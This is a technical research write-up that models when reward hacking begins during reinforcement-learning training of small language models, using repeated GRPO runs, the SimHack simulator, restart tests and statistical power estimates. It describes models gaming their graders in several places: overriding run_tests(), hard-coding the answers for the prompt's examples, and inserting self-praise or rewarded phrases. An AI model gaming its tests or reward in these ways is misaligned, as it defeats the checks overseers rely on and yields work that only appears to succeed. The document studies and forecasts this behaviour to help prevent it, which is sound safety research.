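The forecasts use the share of known hacks on which a checkpoint scores at least 4 for all three abilities. At a share of 0.15, sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away. At 0.35 it was about 40 steps away, and at 0.55 about 20.

The score also predicted how much the policy would hack. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, those with low scores hacked in 5% of rollouts 20 steps later, and those with high scores in 37%. But two rates below 5% can be more than five doublings apart, as 0.1% and 4% are, so the checkpoints with high scores may already have been further along the same growth curve.

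The checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30% of rollouts are better evidence. Twenty steps later, those with low scores were still at 25% and those with high scores had reached 63%. Because they started at similar hacking rates, a single growth law can't easily explain this gap, though noisy measurements or differences between runs could account for some of it. The comparison also doesn't control for the training step. The score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so the step number might predict later hacking nearly as well as the score does.

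The rapid return of hacking after honest training doesn't require a hidden state, because the square-root growth law can explain it from the hacking rate alone. A hidden state could also explain it, since the precursor score had stayed at about 0.7 in the meantime. If the policy takes 22 steps to go from 3% to 25%, then at the same speed it would take 164 steps to reach 25% from a base rate of about 0.09%. Under the plain law, the corresponding base rate is about 0.4% (own calculations), and both are plausible starting points.

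An intervention gives more direct evidence that the precursor matters. Removing the three activation directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on programming without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%. Ordinary failures also became more common, so the intervention did not replace every hack with an honest solution.

The score measures what a model can do, and a high score doesn't always lead to hacking. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model scored 0.82, the highest of several models compared, but hacked in only 48% of rollouts. Its score would be a poor predictor of hacking without information about the reward and the model's other training.

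#### What this means for memoryless models

A model that uses only the visible hacking rate predicts the same future for any two policies with the same rate. If another measurement reliably separates policies that will hack in 20 steps from those that will take 60, the model is wrong, even if it gets the average onset time right. Beigi and colleagues' results are moderate evidence that the model is wrong for their programming tasks.

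Chance can still determine when hidden progress begins. A policy might find its first useful exploit after a memoryless wait, then develop the precursor at a fairly steady pace. The hazard would be constant before that discovery and rise afterwards, so the precursor score would predict the time left much better than the time already waited would.

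## Which experiments would tell the models apart?

Repeated runs of one recipe can rule out some of the models, but not all. Constant-rate discovery and barrier escape both predict exponential waiting times, so even a thousand such runs couldn't separate them. But they predict different effects from changing the recipe.

In the table, a doubled batch means 32 problems per step instead of 16, still with 16 rollouts per problem. The numbers are for a base rate of 0.09% and, in the two models with a barrier, a barrier five times the effective temperature (own calculations). Each entry covers only the wait that its model describes. In a real run, the hack would still need time to spread after a discovery or an escape.

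| Model | Shape of the distribution | CV | Doubled batch | Doubled learning rate | Halved base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic growth | Single spike | 0 | No change | Wait halves | Wait × 1.1, 1.4 or 2, depending on the growth law |
| Constant-rate discovery | Exponential | Close to 1 | Wait halves | No change | Wait doubles |
| Drift with noise | Inverse Gaussian | $\sigma/\sqrt{av}$ | Same mean, CV × 0.7 | Mean halves, CV × 1.4 | Mean × 1.1 |
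| Barrier escape | Exponential | 1 | Wait × 148 | Wait ÷ 24 | No direct effect |
| Nucleation (one seed) | Delay, then exponential | $1/(1+kt_d)$ | Wait after the delay × 148 | Wait after the delay ÷ 24 | Wait × 700 for a seed of ten prompts |
| Origin-fixation (rare hack) | Exponential, then a regular sweep | Close to 1 | Wait halves | Wait and sweep halve | Wait doubles |

### Where the entries come from

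The shape and CV entries come from the earlier formulas. For discovery, the exact CV is $\sqrt{1-q}$, where $q$ is the chance of a discovery per step. In the nucleation entry, $t_d$ is the initial delay and $k$ is the rate at which critical seeds form. The origin-fixation entry assumes that the wait is much longer than the sweep.

Real training never has a CV of zero. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten grokking setups with five random seeds each, and the median CV was 0.08. The highest was 0.18, in a setup where whether the network grokked within the step limit could depend on chance. A CV of around 0.1 is therefore compatible with nearly deterministic growth.

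**Doubling the batch size** leaves the average push unchanged, so deterministic growth takes just as long. In the discovery model, $q \approx np_0$ doubles. In the drift model, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ halves and the mean wait $a/v$ stays the same. In the barrier models, the temperature halves, which multiplies the wait by $e^5 \approx 148$, as calculated earlier. In the origin-fixation model, $N$ doubles, so the wait $1/(2N\mu s)$ halves.

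This last entry is the least certain in the column. The loss is an average over the batch, so a lone hack in a batch twice as large gets half the weight. If its chance of becoming established also halves, that cancels the doubled rate of new hacks, and the wait doesn't change.

Doubling the learning rate $\eta$ halves $T$ in the growth laws, because they fix the product $\eta T$. It doesn't affect discovery, because there is no hack to reinforce yet. In the drift model, it doubles both $v$ and $\sigma$. In the barrier models, it lowers the exponent from 5 to 2.5, which shortens the wait by a factor of 12, and it also doubles the distance each step covers. In the origin-fixation model, it doubles $s$ if the hack's advantage is proportional to the learning rate.

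**Base rate.** Halving $p_0$ adds 0.69 to a log-odds distance of 7.0 under the replicator law and the drift model. It multiplies the wait by $\sqrt2$ under the square-root law and by 2 under the plain law. The waits for discovery and origin-fixation also double, since they are proportional to $1/p_0$ and $1/\mu$. Kramers' formula doesn't contain $p_0$, so the base rate matters there only if it changes the barrier. The nucleation entry uses the toy rule with 50 prompts and a critical size of ten, where lowering each prompt's hacking rate from 2% to 1% makes a chance seed about 700 times rarer. This column is the hardest to test because a different base rate usually requires a different hack or starting model, and either one changes more than the rate.

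### A larger batch can shorten or lengthen the wait

The models' predictions differ most in the batch column. A hack with a base rate of one in a million takes about 3,900 steps to discover with 256 rollouts per step, 1,950 with 512 and 980 with 1,024. A barrier escape that takes 100 steps with 256 rollouts would take about 14,800 with 512 and 330 million with 1,024. Under AdamW, where the temperature falls only with the square root of the batch size, the same escape would take about 790 steps with 512 rollouts and 14,800 with 1,024 (own calculations).

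Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, used an artificial test function to test the exponential dependence. When they varied the batch size, the learning rate and the sharpness of the minimum, the escape times followed their formula with correlations above 0.99. *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima* (2021) derives the same direction of dependence from a related formula, but notes that the formula fails in the limit of very long times.

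Dong's experiments with language models suggest the opposite. When the training text contained enough repeated passages for the circuit to form, the wait was proportional to the batch size to the power −0.33, so doubling the batch size shortened it by about 20%. This fits Dong's finding that batch noise doesn't act as a temperature.

If doubling the batch makes the wait many times longer, that is strong evidence for a barrier that batch noise helps the policy cross. A shorter wait is less informative, because it counts against Kramers' formula but doesn't rule out the kind of barrier Dong describes.

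### Adding rollouts per prompt is a different experiment

Enlarging a batch by sampling more rollouts per problem also changes the size of GRPO's updates. While a hack is rare, the average push toward it is proportional to $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts per problem. Going from 16 to 32 rollouts raises the push by 44% and shortens the time deterministic growth takes by 30% (own calculation). The discovery and deterministic-growth models therefore both predict an earlier onset.

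Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem with 16 problems in every step, so the total number of rollouts per step also rose, from 256 to 1,024. The earlier onset with more rollouts could therefore come from faster discovery or from stronger updates.

Two comparisons with the default of 16 problems and 16 rollouts would separate the explanations:

- With 32 problems and 16 rollouts each, discovery takes half as long and deterministic growth takes the same time.
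- With 8 problems and 32 rollouts each, the total is still 256, so discovery takes the same time and deterministic growth is 30% faster.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) used the second kind of comparison to study how well a batch estimates the true gradient. It divided a fixed total number of rollouts into groups of different sizes. With 4,096 rollouts, groups of 16 gave GRPO almost the same accuracy as the best group size in every setting. But that accuracy is for the whole gradient, and a rare hack contributes very little to it.

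Noise also depends on whether the batch grows through larger groups or more groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the variance of a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, as long as no single rollout can change the estimate much. A rare hack violates this condition, so enlarging the groups doesn't reduce its noise, as calculated earlier for the two-action model, but adding groups does.

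*Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that silent groups shrink the whole update because they still count in the average. When it reduced the share of rollouts with zero advantage from about 40% to 28%, the gradient became 1.16 times as large, close to the 1.2 expected from the reduced dilution. AdamW's rescaling may cancel part of this change, so an experiment should record the sizes of both the gradient and the actual weight updates.

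### The restart test

Suppose new runs of a recipe take 90 steps on average to reach a hacking rate of one half, and one run got there at step 90. We can go back to its checkpoint from step 70 and continue it many times with fresh random seeds. If the original onset was due to luck in sampling, the continuations will take about 90 more steps on average, just like new runs. If the weights at step 70 were already close to hacking, the continuations will take about 20 more steps.

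*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) applied the same idea to bacteria. One population in Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment had evolved to feed on citrate. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes how Blount regrew frozen samples from different points in that population's past. Citrate users evolved much more often from later samples than from earlier ones. If the ability had required only a single very rare mutation, it should have been equally likely to evolve from any sample, so the population had probably changed in a way that made the ability easier to evolve.

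The models predict different results for a checkpoint from step 40 (own calculations, again with a mean onset of 90):

- **Deterministic growth:** every continuation takes exactly 50 more steps.
- **Constant-rate discovery and barrier escape:** if the event hasn't happened yet, the remaining times have the same exponential distribution as in new runs, with a mean of 90.
- **Drift with noise:** the average checkpoint has 50 steps left. With $\sigma = 0.30$, this varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 24 steps.
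- **Nucleation:** once the initial delay is over, the remaining wait is shorter than in new runs by the length of that delay. If the checkpoint contains a seed of critical size, about half of the continuations hack soon and the others fall back.
- **Origin-fixation:** a checkpoint without an established hack has the full wait ahead of it, and one with an established hack has only the rest of the sweep.

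#### Luck or stored differences?

Checkpoints from several runs can show how much of the variation comes from each source. If $R$ is the remaining time and $W$ stands for the saved state, then

$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(R \mid W)]}_{\text{luck after the checkpoint}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[R \mid W])}_{\text{differences already stored}}.$$

The first term is the average variance among continuations of the same checkpoint, and the second is the variance of the checkpoints' true means. Observed means also vary by chance, so with $m$ continuations per checkpoint, we estimate the second term by subtracting the first term divided by $m$ from the variance of the observed means. A memoryless model predicts a second term of zero before the event. In the drift model, the stored share grows steadily and reaches 44% by step 40 (own calculation, which ignores runs that have already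 crossed).

#### What to save and which runs to choose

The weights alone aren't enough for a clean restart. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) also restored the optimizer's buffers and the state of the random-number generator, then checked that the next update was identical. A restart test needs the same check once, followed by continuations with new random states. The prompts should keep their original order, since it is part of the training setup. A constant learning rate is preferable, because otherwise a checkpoint from step 40 would continue at a lower rate than a new run starts with.

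To estimate the two terms, experimenters have to fix the checkpoint step in advance and use the same step for every run. Choosing runs by the shape of their curves would distort the result. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which launched thousands of perturbed branches per run, first screened 1,000 runs of one task for a long plateau and a sharp transition, and only 105 met all the criteria. Such screening helps in studying how the transition works, but the selected runs no longer represent the distribution of onset times.

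### How many runs are enough?

#### Runs that end too early

If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of the mean wait is the number of steps observed before onset, summed over all runs, divided by the number of onsets. Suppose ten runs stop at step 100. Six have onsets at steps 12, 25, 38, 51, 70 and 88, and four have not hacked by the end. The estimate is $(284 + 400)/6 = 114$ steps. Leaving out the four censored runs would give 47, and recording their onsets as 100 would give 68.

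Dong checked the effect of censoring by repeating the affected experiments with twice as many steps. In all three cases, the original medians that accounted for censored runs matched the new results exactly, while the original medians of only the successful runs were 15 to 19% too low.

These corrections assume that the stopping time does not depend on how close a run is to hacking. If someone stops a run because the hacking rate has started to rise, the remaining data will make onsets look later than they are.

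#### When no run hacks

If each run hacks with probability $P$ within the step limit, the chance that none of $n$ runs does is $(1-P)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $P$ is about $3/n$, so if no run hacks, $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper bound on $P$. Ten runs without a hack give a bound of about 30% (26% by the exact formula), and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 such runs.

The bound applies only up to the step limit. Ten 200-step runs without a hack also limit a constant hazard to about 3 in 2,000 per step, but a hazard that rises over training could be far higher at step 300.

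#### Testing for a constant hazard

If onset times were exponential with a median of 80 steps, a run would reach step 40 without an onset with probability $2^{-40/80} = 0.71$. The chance that all ten runs do so is $0.71^{10}$, or about 3%, so that result would be fairly good evidence against this model.

The test is likely to succeed if the real process is much more regular. If onset times follow an inverse Gaussian distribution with a mean of 90 steps and a CV of 0.4, all ten runs would pass step 40 without onset about 76% of the time (own calculation).

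A constant hazard with a longer median could also explain the missing early onsets. When every run has reached onset, we can test this without assuming a median by comparing the earliest onset $m$ with the mean onset $\bar t$. If the hazard is constant, onset times are exponential, and the chance of a ratio $m/\bar t$ at least as high as the observed one is $(1 - m/\bar t)^{n-1}$ for $n$ runs. For ten runs with an earliest onset at step 40 and a mean of 90, that chance is 0.5% (own calculation).

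The restart test can be even more decisive. It runs ten continuations from a step-60 checkpoint for another 60 steps each. If the wait were memoryless with a mean of 90 steps, the probability that all ten would hack in that time would be only 0.07%. At the average computing time per step of the 4B runs by Deng and colleagues, the 600 steps would take about 150 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 490 for ten new runs (own calculations).

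#### Pairs that ten runs can't separate

Drift with noise and origin-fixation can look almost the same. With the parameters used earlier, their CVs are 0.40 and 0.44, but an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.11. Telling them apart by CV alone would take roughly 400 runs.

Drift and single-seed nucleation are also hard to distinguish. If both have a mean onset time of 90 steps and a CV of 0.4, nucleation has a delay of 54 steps, during which no run can hack. Under the drift model, about 13% of runs hack before step 54, so there is about a one-in-four chance that none of ten runs would. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 22 runs, even if we know the length of the delay in advance (own calculations).

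Distinguishing discovery from barrier escape requires runs with two batch sizes. If waits are exponentially distributed and there are ten runs per batch size, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a halved wait 45% of the time and an eightfold increase more than 99% of the time. Detecting the halved wait with 80% probability takes about 26 runs per batch size (own calculations). Those runs would take at least 2,500 GPU-hours for the 4B model. For the 0.6B model that Deng and colleagues also trained, they would take about 700, not counting the extra GPU-hours for the doubled batches.

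Pairing runs across training conditions can reduce the number needed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) recommends it because tiny differences in the order of additions decided the outcome for a sixth of the seeds in its small network. Using the same seed is of limited help when the batch size changes, since the runs diverge at the first step. Continuing the same checkpoints with both batch sizes works better, because differences between checkpoints then affect both batch sizes equally.

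## What do repeated training runs show?

Most of the evidence comes from the SimHack study (October 2026), in which Deng and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with GRPO. They did 325 runs under 33 recipes, which produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 runs, the flaw was the `run_tests()` override from the running example. In the other 20, the flaw rewarded the model for hard-coding the examples shown in the prompt. They measured onset in every run as $t_{50}$, the first step at which half the rollouts hack.

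The most useful data for testing the onset models come from eight recipes for the 4B model, each run ten times. Runs of the same recipe share their prompt order and settings and differ only in their random seeds. The onset times of individual runs appear only in plots, and the planned dataset has not yet been released, so their spread has to be inferred from the summary statistics.

### A simulator that tracks behaviour

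SimHack is also the name of the simulator that Deng and colleagues built to predict onset times. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else, rather than the model's billions of weights. The starting probabilities come from 1,024 rollouts of the untrained model on each prompt.

If the recipe uses 16 rollouts on prompt $i$, the simulator starts each training step by drawing 16 independent outcomes from that prompt's three probabilities (a multinomial draw). It then assigns each outcome its reward and computes its advantage relative to the other outcomes on the same prompt, as in GRPO.

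The simulator then changes the probabilities on all prompts. For prompt $i$ and behaviour $k$ (correct or hacking), it keeps an offset $\Delta_{ik}$, which is how far training has moved the behaviour's score since the start. The score is the log of the behaviour's probability divided by the probability of "something else". Each step produces an update signal

$$g_{ik} = A_{ik}\,\Delta_{ik} + b_{ik}.$$

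The multiplicative part, $A_{ik}\Delta_{ik}$, amplifies or weakens what training has already changed, while the additive part, $b_{ik}$, introduces new changes. Both $A$ and $b$ depend on which outcomes appeared in the batch. All offsets are zero at the start, so only the additive part can produce the first change.

In an invented example, 20% of rollouts on one prompt are correct and 0.1% are hacks. After some training, the hack's offset is 2, which puts its probability at 0.73%. If the current batch gives $A = 0.02$ and $b = 0.05$, the signal is $0.02 \times 2 + 0.05 = 0.09$. Adding it to the offset raises the hacking probability to 0.80%. The real simulator first averages the signal with earlier ones, to imitate the optimizer's momentum, and scales the result by the learning rate before adding it to the offset.

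Outcomes on one prompt can affect every other prompt. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, a full table of these effects would need almost four million entries (own calculation), far too many to learn from a few runs. The simulator instead gives each pair of prompt and behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other pairs and one for how they influence it. Multiplying the first list of one pair by the second list of another gives the effect of the first pair on the second. Correct answers on one prompt can therefore raise or lower the chance of hacking on another, even if the batch contains no hacks.

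Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of the 0.6B model, choosing the values that made the observed outcomes most likely. They then simulated each 4B recipe 100 times, using the 4B model's own starting probabilities. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less compute than three runs of the 4B model.

Simulated runs of the same recipe differ only in the outcomes they sample by chance. If their onset times vary about as much as those of real runs, sampling luck is enough to explain the variation in the real runs. The plotted distributions look broadly similar, but the paper doesn't report a measure of spread that would settle whether they are.

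### How good are the predictions?

To get a baseline for the simulator, Deng and colleagues split the ten real runs of each recipe into halves of five and used one half to forecast the other. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

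A simulator fitted to a smaller model predicted the typical onset better than five runs of the actual recipe did, and it also ranked the recipes more accurately.

The comparison puts the real runs at a disadvantage. If ten onset times are split into two halves, the median of one half is always among the five earliest and the median of the other is always among the five latest. A forecast near the middle of all ten lies between these medians, so its average error is about half the error of using one half to forecast the other. That error was 23.5%, and half of it is 11.8%, almost exactly SimHack's error. Even someone who knew each recipe's true long-run median would have an average error of about 17% on this test, because the ten real runs scatter around it (own calculations). SimHack's error was lower than that, probably partly because of luck.

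The 20th percentile is more relevant to safety, because it marks how long training can continue before a fifth of runs have reached onset. The loss penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. The simulator has almost no advantage here. Of the seven recipes where the losses aren't zero, it does better than the five real runs on four and worse on three. It seems to predict the centre of the distribution better than its early tail.

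A good forecast of the median also does not show whether onset is memoryless. A simulator could predict the median of an exponential distribution well even if the onset time in each run were unpredictable.

### How widely do onset times scatter?

The more the onset times of a recipe's ten runs vary, the further apart the medians of the two halves tend to be. For a normal distribution, the absolute difference between the medians of two groups of five averages about 0.60 standard deviations. The last column of the table gives a rough CV estimated from these differences using that ratio, with a small correction because the error is relative to a median that itself varies (own estimates).

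| Recipe for the 4B model | Average difference between halves | SimHack's error | Rough CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems first | 9% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Random order, no. 1 | 17% | 13% | 0.27 |
| Random order, 64 rollouts per problem | 22% | 8% | 0.35 |
| Hack-prone problems first | 27% | 8% | 0.42 |
| Random order, no. 2 | 28% | 14% | 0.43 |
| Random order, 32 rollouts per problem | 40% | 19% | 0.58 |
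| Hack-prone problems last | 45% | 18% | 0.63 |
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | unknown |

Excluding the last recipe, where most runs probably never reached onset, the halves differ by 27% on average, which corresponds to a CV near 0.4. For a distribution with a longer late tail, such as the inverse Gaussian, the same difference would correspond to a CV of about 0.45.

If waiting times were exponentially distributed (CV of 1) with a median of 100 steps, and every run stopped at step 200, the medians of two groups of five runs would differ by about 88% on average (own calculation). The difference was much smaller for every recipe.

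Early stopping probably did not hide the long tail of an exponential. Deng and colleagues recorded the final step as the onset for runs that never reached one half, which makes the times look more alike. But about 60% of the runs would have to end without an onset to bring the expected difference down to 27% (own calculation). The median would then be the final step in nearly every recipe, leaving little difference between recipes to rank. The curriculum experiments support the same conclusion. Their best prompt orders had onsets 96.6% later, on average, than four standard orders. If no onset can be later than step 200, the average onset for those standard orders must be about step 100 or earlier.

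The CV estimates are much less reliable for single recipes. If about half the runs of a recipe never hack, the median of each half of the split jumps between an ordinary onset and the final step, depending on which runs it contains. The halves then look further apart than a normal distribution with the same spread would suggest. This could have happened in the recipe with hack-prone problems last. The difference between 0.15 and 0.63 might also be partly chance, since each value is based on ten runs.

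### The running example again

In the running example, all three runs without an intervention began hacking at around steps 80 to 100. If onset times were exponentially distributed with a median of 90 steps, a single run would start hacking in that window 7.7% of the time, and all three would do so about 0.05% of the time (own calculation).

That number overstates the evidence, because the window was taken from the runs. A fairer test lets the 20-step window fall anywhere. Three exponential waits would then land within 20 steps of each other about 2% of the time (own calculation), which is still fairly good evidence against a constant hazard. Even with a mean of 90 and a CV of 0.4, three runs would be this close together only about 8% of the time. The narrow range in the running example was therefore probably partly due to chance, and a ten-run repeat would likely show more scatter.

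A later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), suggests as much. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same kind of programming task for 400 steps, twice as long as the original runs, with ten seeds per setting. They note some variability in when hacking emerges. Wong and colleagues' seeds also shuffle the order of the problems, which Deng and colleagues kept fixed across seeds, so the onset times in the later study would probably have a higher CV.

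Wong and colleagues also report that the model solves about 35% of problems honestly when hacking breaks out. At that rate, hacks outnumber correct answers once they exceed about 26% of rollouts (own calculation), so onset by this definition comes before $t_{50}$.

### What makes onset earlier or later?

#### The starting rate

In the SimHack runs, a higher hacking rate before training didn't guarantee an earlier onset. In Prime Intellect's experiments with planted words, rarer words took longer to spread. These results are compatible because Prime Intellect compared different words in the same model, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies on the same loophole. Such policies also differ in how well they program and in how learning on one problem carries over to others.

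The average rate also does not show which problems the hacks occur on. If every problem had a hacking rate of 0.09%, about 40% of the problems would have no hacks in 1,024 rollouts each (own calculation). The simulator has to use an assumed small positive rate for these problems because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

#### More rollouts per problem

Going from 16 to 32 or 64 rollouts per problem can make onset earlier, either because the policy finds a hack sooner or because the updates are stronger. The paper's plots would be enough to check which effect is larger if the runs had the same prompt order, but in the eight recipes above, the runs with 32 and 64 rollouts use a different random order from the two default runs with 16.

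#### The order of the problems

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to compare prompt orders and picked four promising hand-made ones. They then trained real models on these and on four standard orders (random, hack-prone first, hack-prone last and easy first). Across all eight orders, the simulated and real medians had a rank correlation of 0.79. The hand-made orders delayed onset and also raised honest accuracy, measured before hacking took over, by a relative 4.7%.

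Changing the order of the prompts can almost double the wait before onset, which is difficult to explain if onset depends on one rare event with a fixed probability. All eight orders contain the same prompts, so they have the same average base rate over a full pass. The simplest explanation is that the hack's growth depends on what else is in the batch.

Two results support this, although they seem to conflict. In the SimHack runs, putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems can reduce hacking. Easy-first training leaves the hard problems for later, and honest solutions to those are rare and offer little competition to a hack, as Deng and colleagues suggest. Adding easy problems to the mix increases honest success, which weakens the hack's advantage.

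Hacks on some problems also seem to promote hacks elsewhere more strongly than hacks on others do. The simulator's additive term estimates the strength of this effect for each problem. In the environment with visible examples, the problem with the highest estimate asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. The model's sample answer returned the right number for three example grids and 0 for everything else. Because the estimate comes from a fitted simulator, it is only indirect evidence that a hack on this problem sets off the others.

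#### Whether the hack goes along with good work

Wang and colleagues measured onset for eight combinations of a rewarded irrelevant feature and a dataset, with one run each. Hacking never began in two of them, blessing phrases in the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct and a fixed format in the medical dataset HealthBench. For the other six, they also measured the association between the feature and real success during the first 60 steps. The odds ratio below divides the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value below 1 means that successful answers contained it less often.

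| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Features more strongly associated with good answers generally took over sooner (rank correlation −0.83, own calculation). Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. In a first-passage model, this would be extra drift towards the hack. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the features also differ in how easily the model produces them, which could also affect the timing.

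Pooling these six runs as if they shared a training recipe would give a coefficient of variation of 0.74 (own calculation), but the spread comes mostly from differences between the runs' hacks rather than from chance.

Beigi and colleagues place the onset near step 164, based on curves averaged over runs. Averaging hides how much the onset varies between runs and makes the rise look slower than in a single run, because different runs start rising at different times.

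### Which models survive?

The data are strong evidence against any model in which the whole wait is exponential, including constant-rate discovery and simple barrier escape. Discovery does happen, but too quickly to add much variation. For a mean onset of 90 steps and a CV of 0.4, the standard deviation of onset is 36 steps. The wait for the first hack in the running example has a standard deviation of only about 4 steps, so it accounts for less than 2% of the variance in onset (own calculation).

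An exponential wait followed by regular growth is harder to rule out. A barrier escape averaging 36 steps and a growth phase of 54 steps would have the same mean and CV, and so would a single nucleation event with a delay of 54 steps. Onset came earlier with more rollouts, which is evidence against a barrier that batch noise helps the policy cross, but larger groups also had stronger updates, which makes this evidence harder to interpret. The runs with the lower learning rate don't distinguish barrier escape from slow growth, because both would leave most of those runs unfinished.

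Nucleation with many seeds should give a CV of around 0.1. Of the recipes in the table, only easy-first training comes close, and there are simpler explanations for a low spread.

Purely deterministic growth predicts no spread, so it is wrong, but growth with sampling noise does much better. The earlier calculation, which assumed that hacks occur at random times and each give an equal push, gave a CV of 0.16. If the real value is 0.4, the timing of hacks explains about a sixth of the variance (own calculation). The rest would have to come from differences in the size of the pushes, from honest updates that also change the hacking rate, or from which problems the first hacks appear on. SimHack includes all three, which may be why it works without an explicit rare event.

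The growth laws don't fit every run. In the format run by Wang and colleagues, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Under a simple growth law, a larger bonus should speed up the rise unless the algorithm's normalization cancels the effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow rise to the format being hard for the model to write, a difficulty that the two-action model leaves out.

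The model of drift with noise fits a CV of 0.4 if the noise is about 0.30 per step in log-odds. This fit is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has measured the noise independently, and adjusting the noise lets the model match almost any CV.

Origin-fixation fits the default recipes surprisingly well. With a 5% advantage, it predicted a CV of 0.44 at the running example's base rate, which looked too high next to the three runs between steps 80 and 100 but is close to what the ten-run recipes suggest. The model also predicts that the CV will fall to 0.29 with 32 rollouts per problem and 0.20 with 64, as new copies of the hack become plentiful (own calculation). The rough estimates for those recipes, 0.58 and 0.35, don't show the expected decline, but they are too imprecise to refute the prediction. Drift with noise predicts a smaller fall of about 30% from 16 to 64 rollouts (own calculation),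 which the data can't exclude either.

SimHack predicts the median onset well without a variable for a hidden precursor, such as a growing ability to reason about the tests. It uses only the current behaviour probabilities and a running average of recent updates. For a hack as simple as the `run_tests()` override, visible behaviour may therefore be nearly all the information that matters. The precursor that Beigi and colleagues found could still matter for their larger model, which had to learn less obvious exploits.

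### Small models, easy hacks

These results cover a narrow range of conditions. SimHack's models have at most four billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues trained them without written reasoning. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A simple rule for how behaviour spreads between prompts may work less well when training can change all the weights.

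The hacks were also present before training, at a base rate of 0.09%. At that rate, several usually appear within the first 20 steps, so these runs can't test the case where the first hack takes thousands of steps to appear, for which constant-rate discovery and origin-fixation both predict a CV close to 1. Hacks are even more frequent in other environments. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems and found shortcuts in about a fifth of them (own calculation from their counts), so training that starts from a policy like that would leave hardly any wait to measure.

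Researchers planted or at least knew about all the loopholes discussed here, so they could count the hacks reliably. In a large environment with unknown flaws, some hacks would go unnoticed until well after onset.

Experiments in which no hacking appears are also less likely to produce onset data. EleutherAI, for example, had trouble getting Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to hack. A published collection of onset times contains few such cases, so it probably makes onset look earlier and more regular than it is across all environments where a hack is possible.
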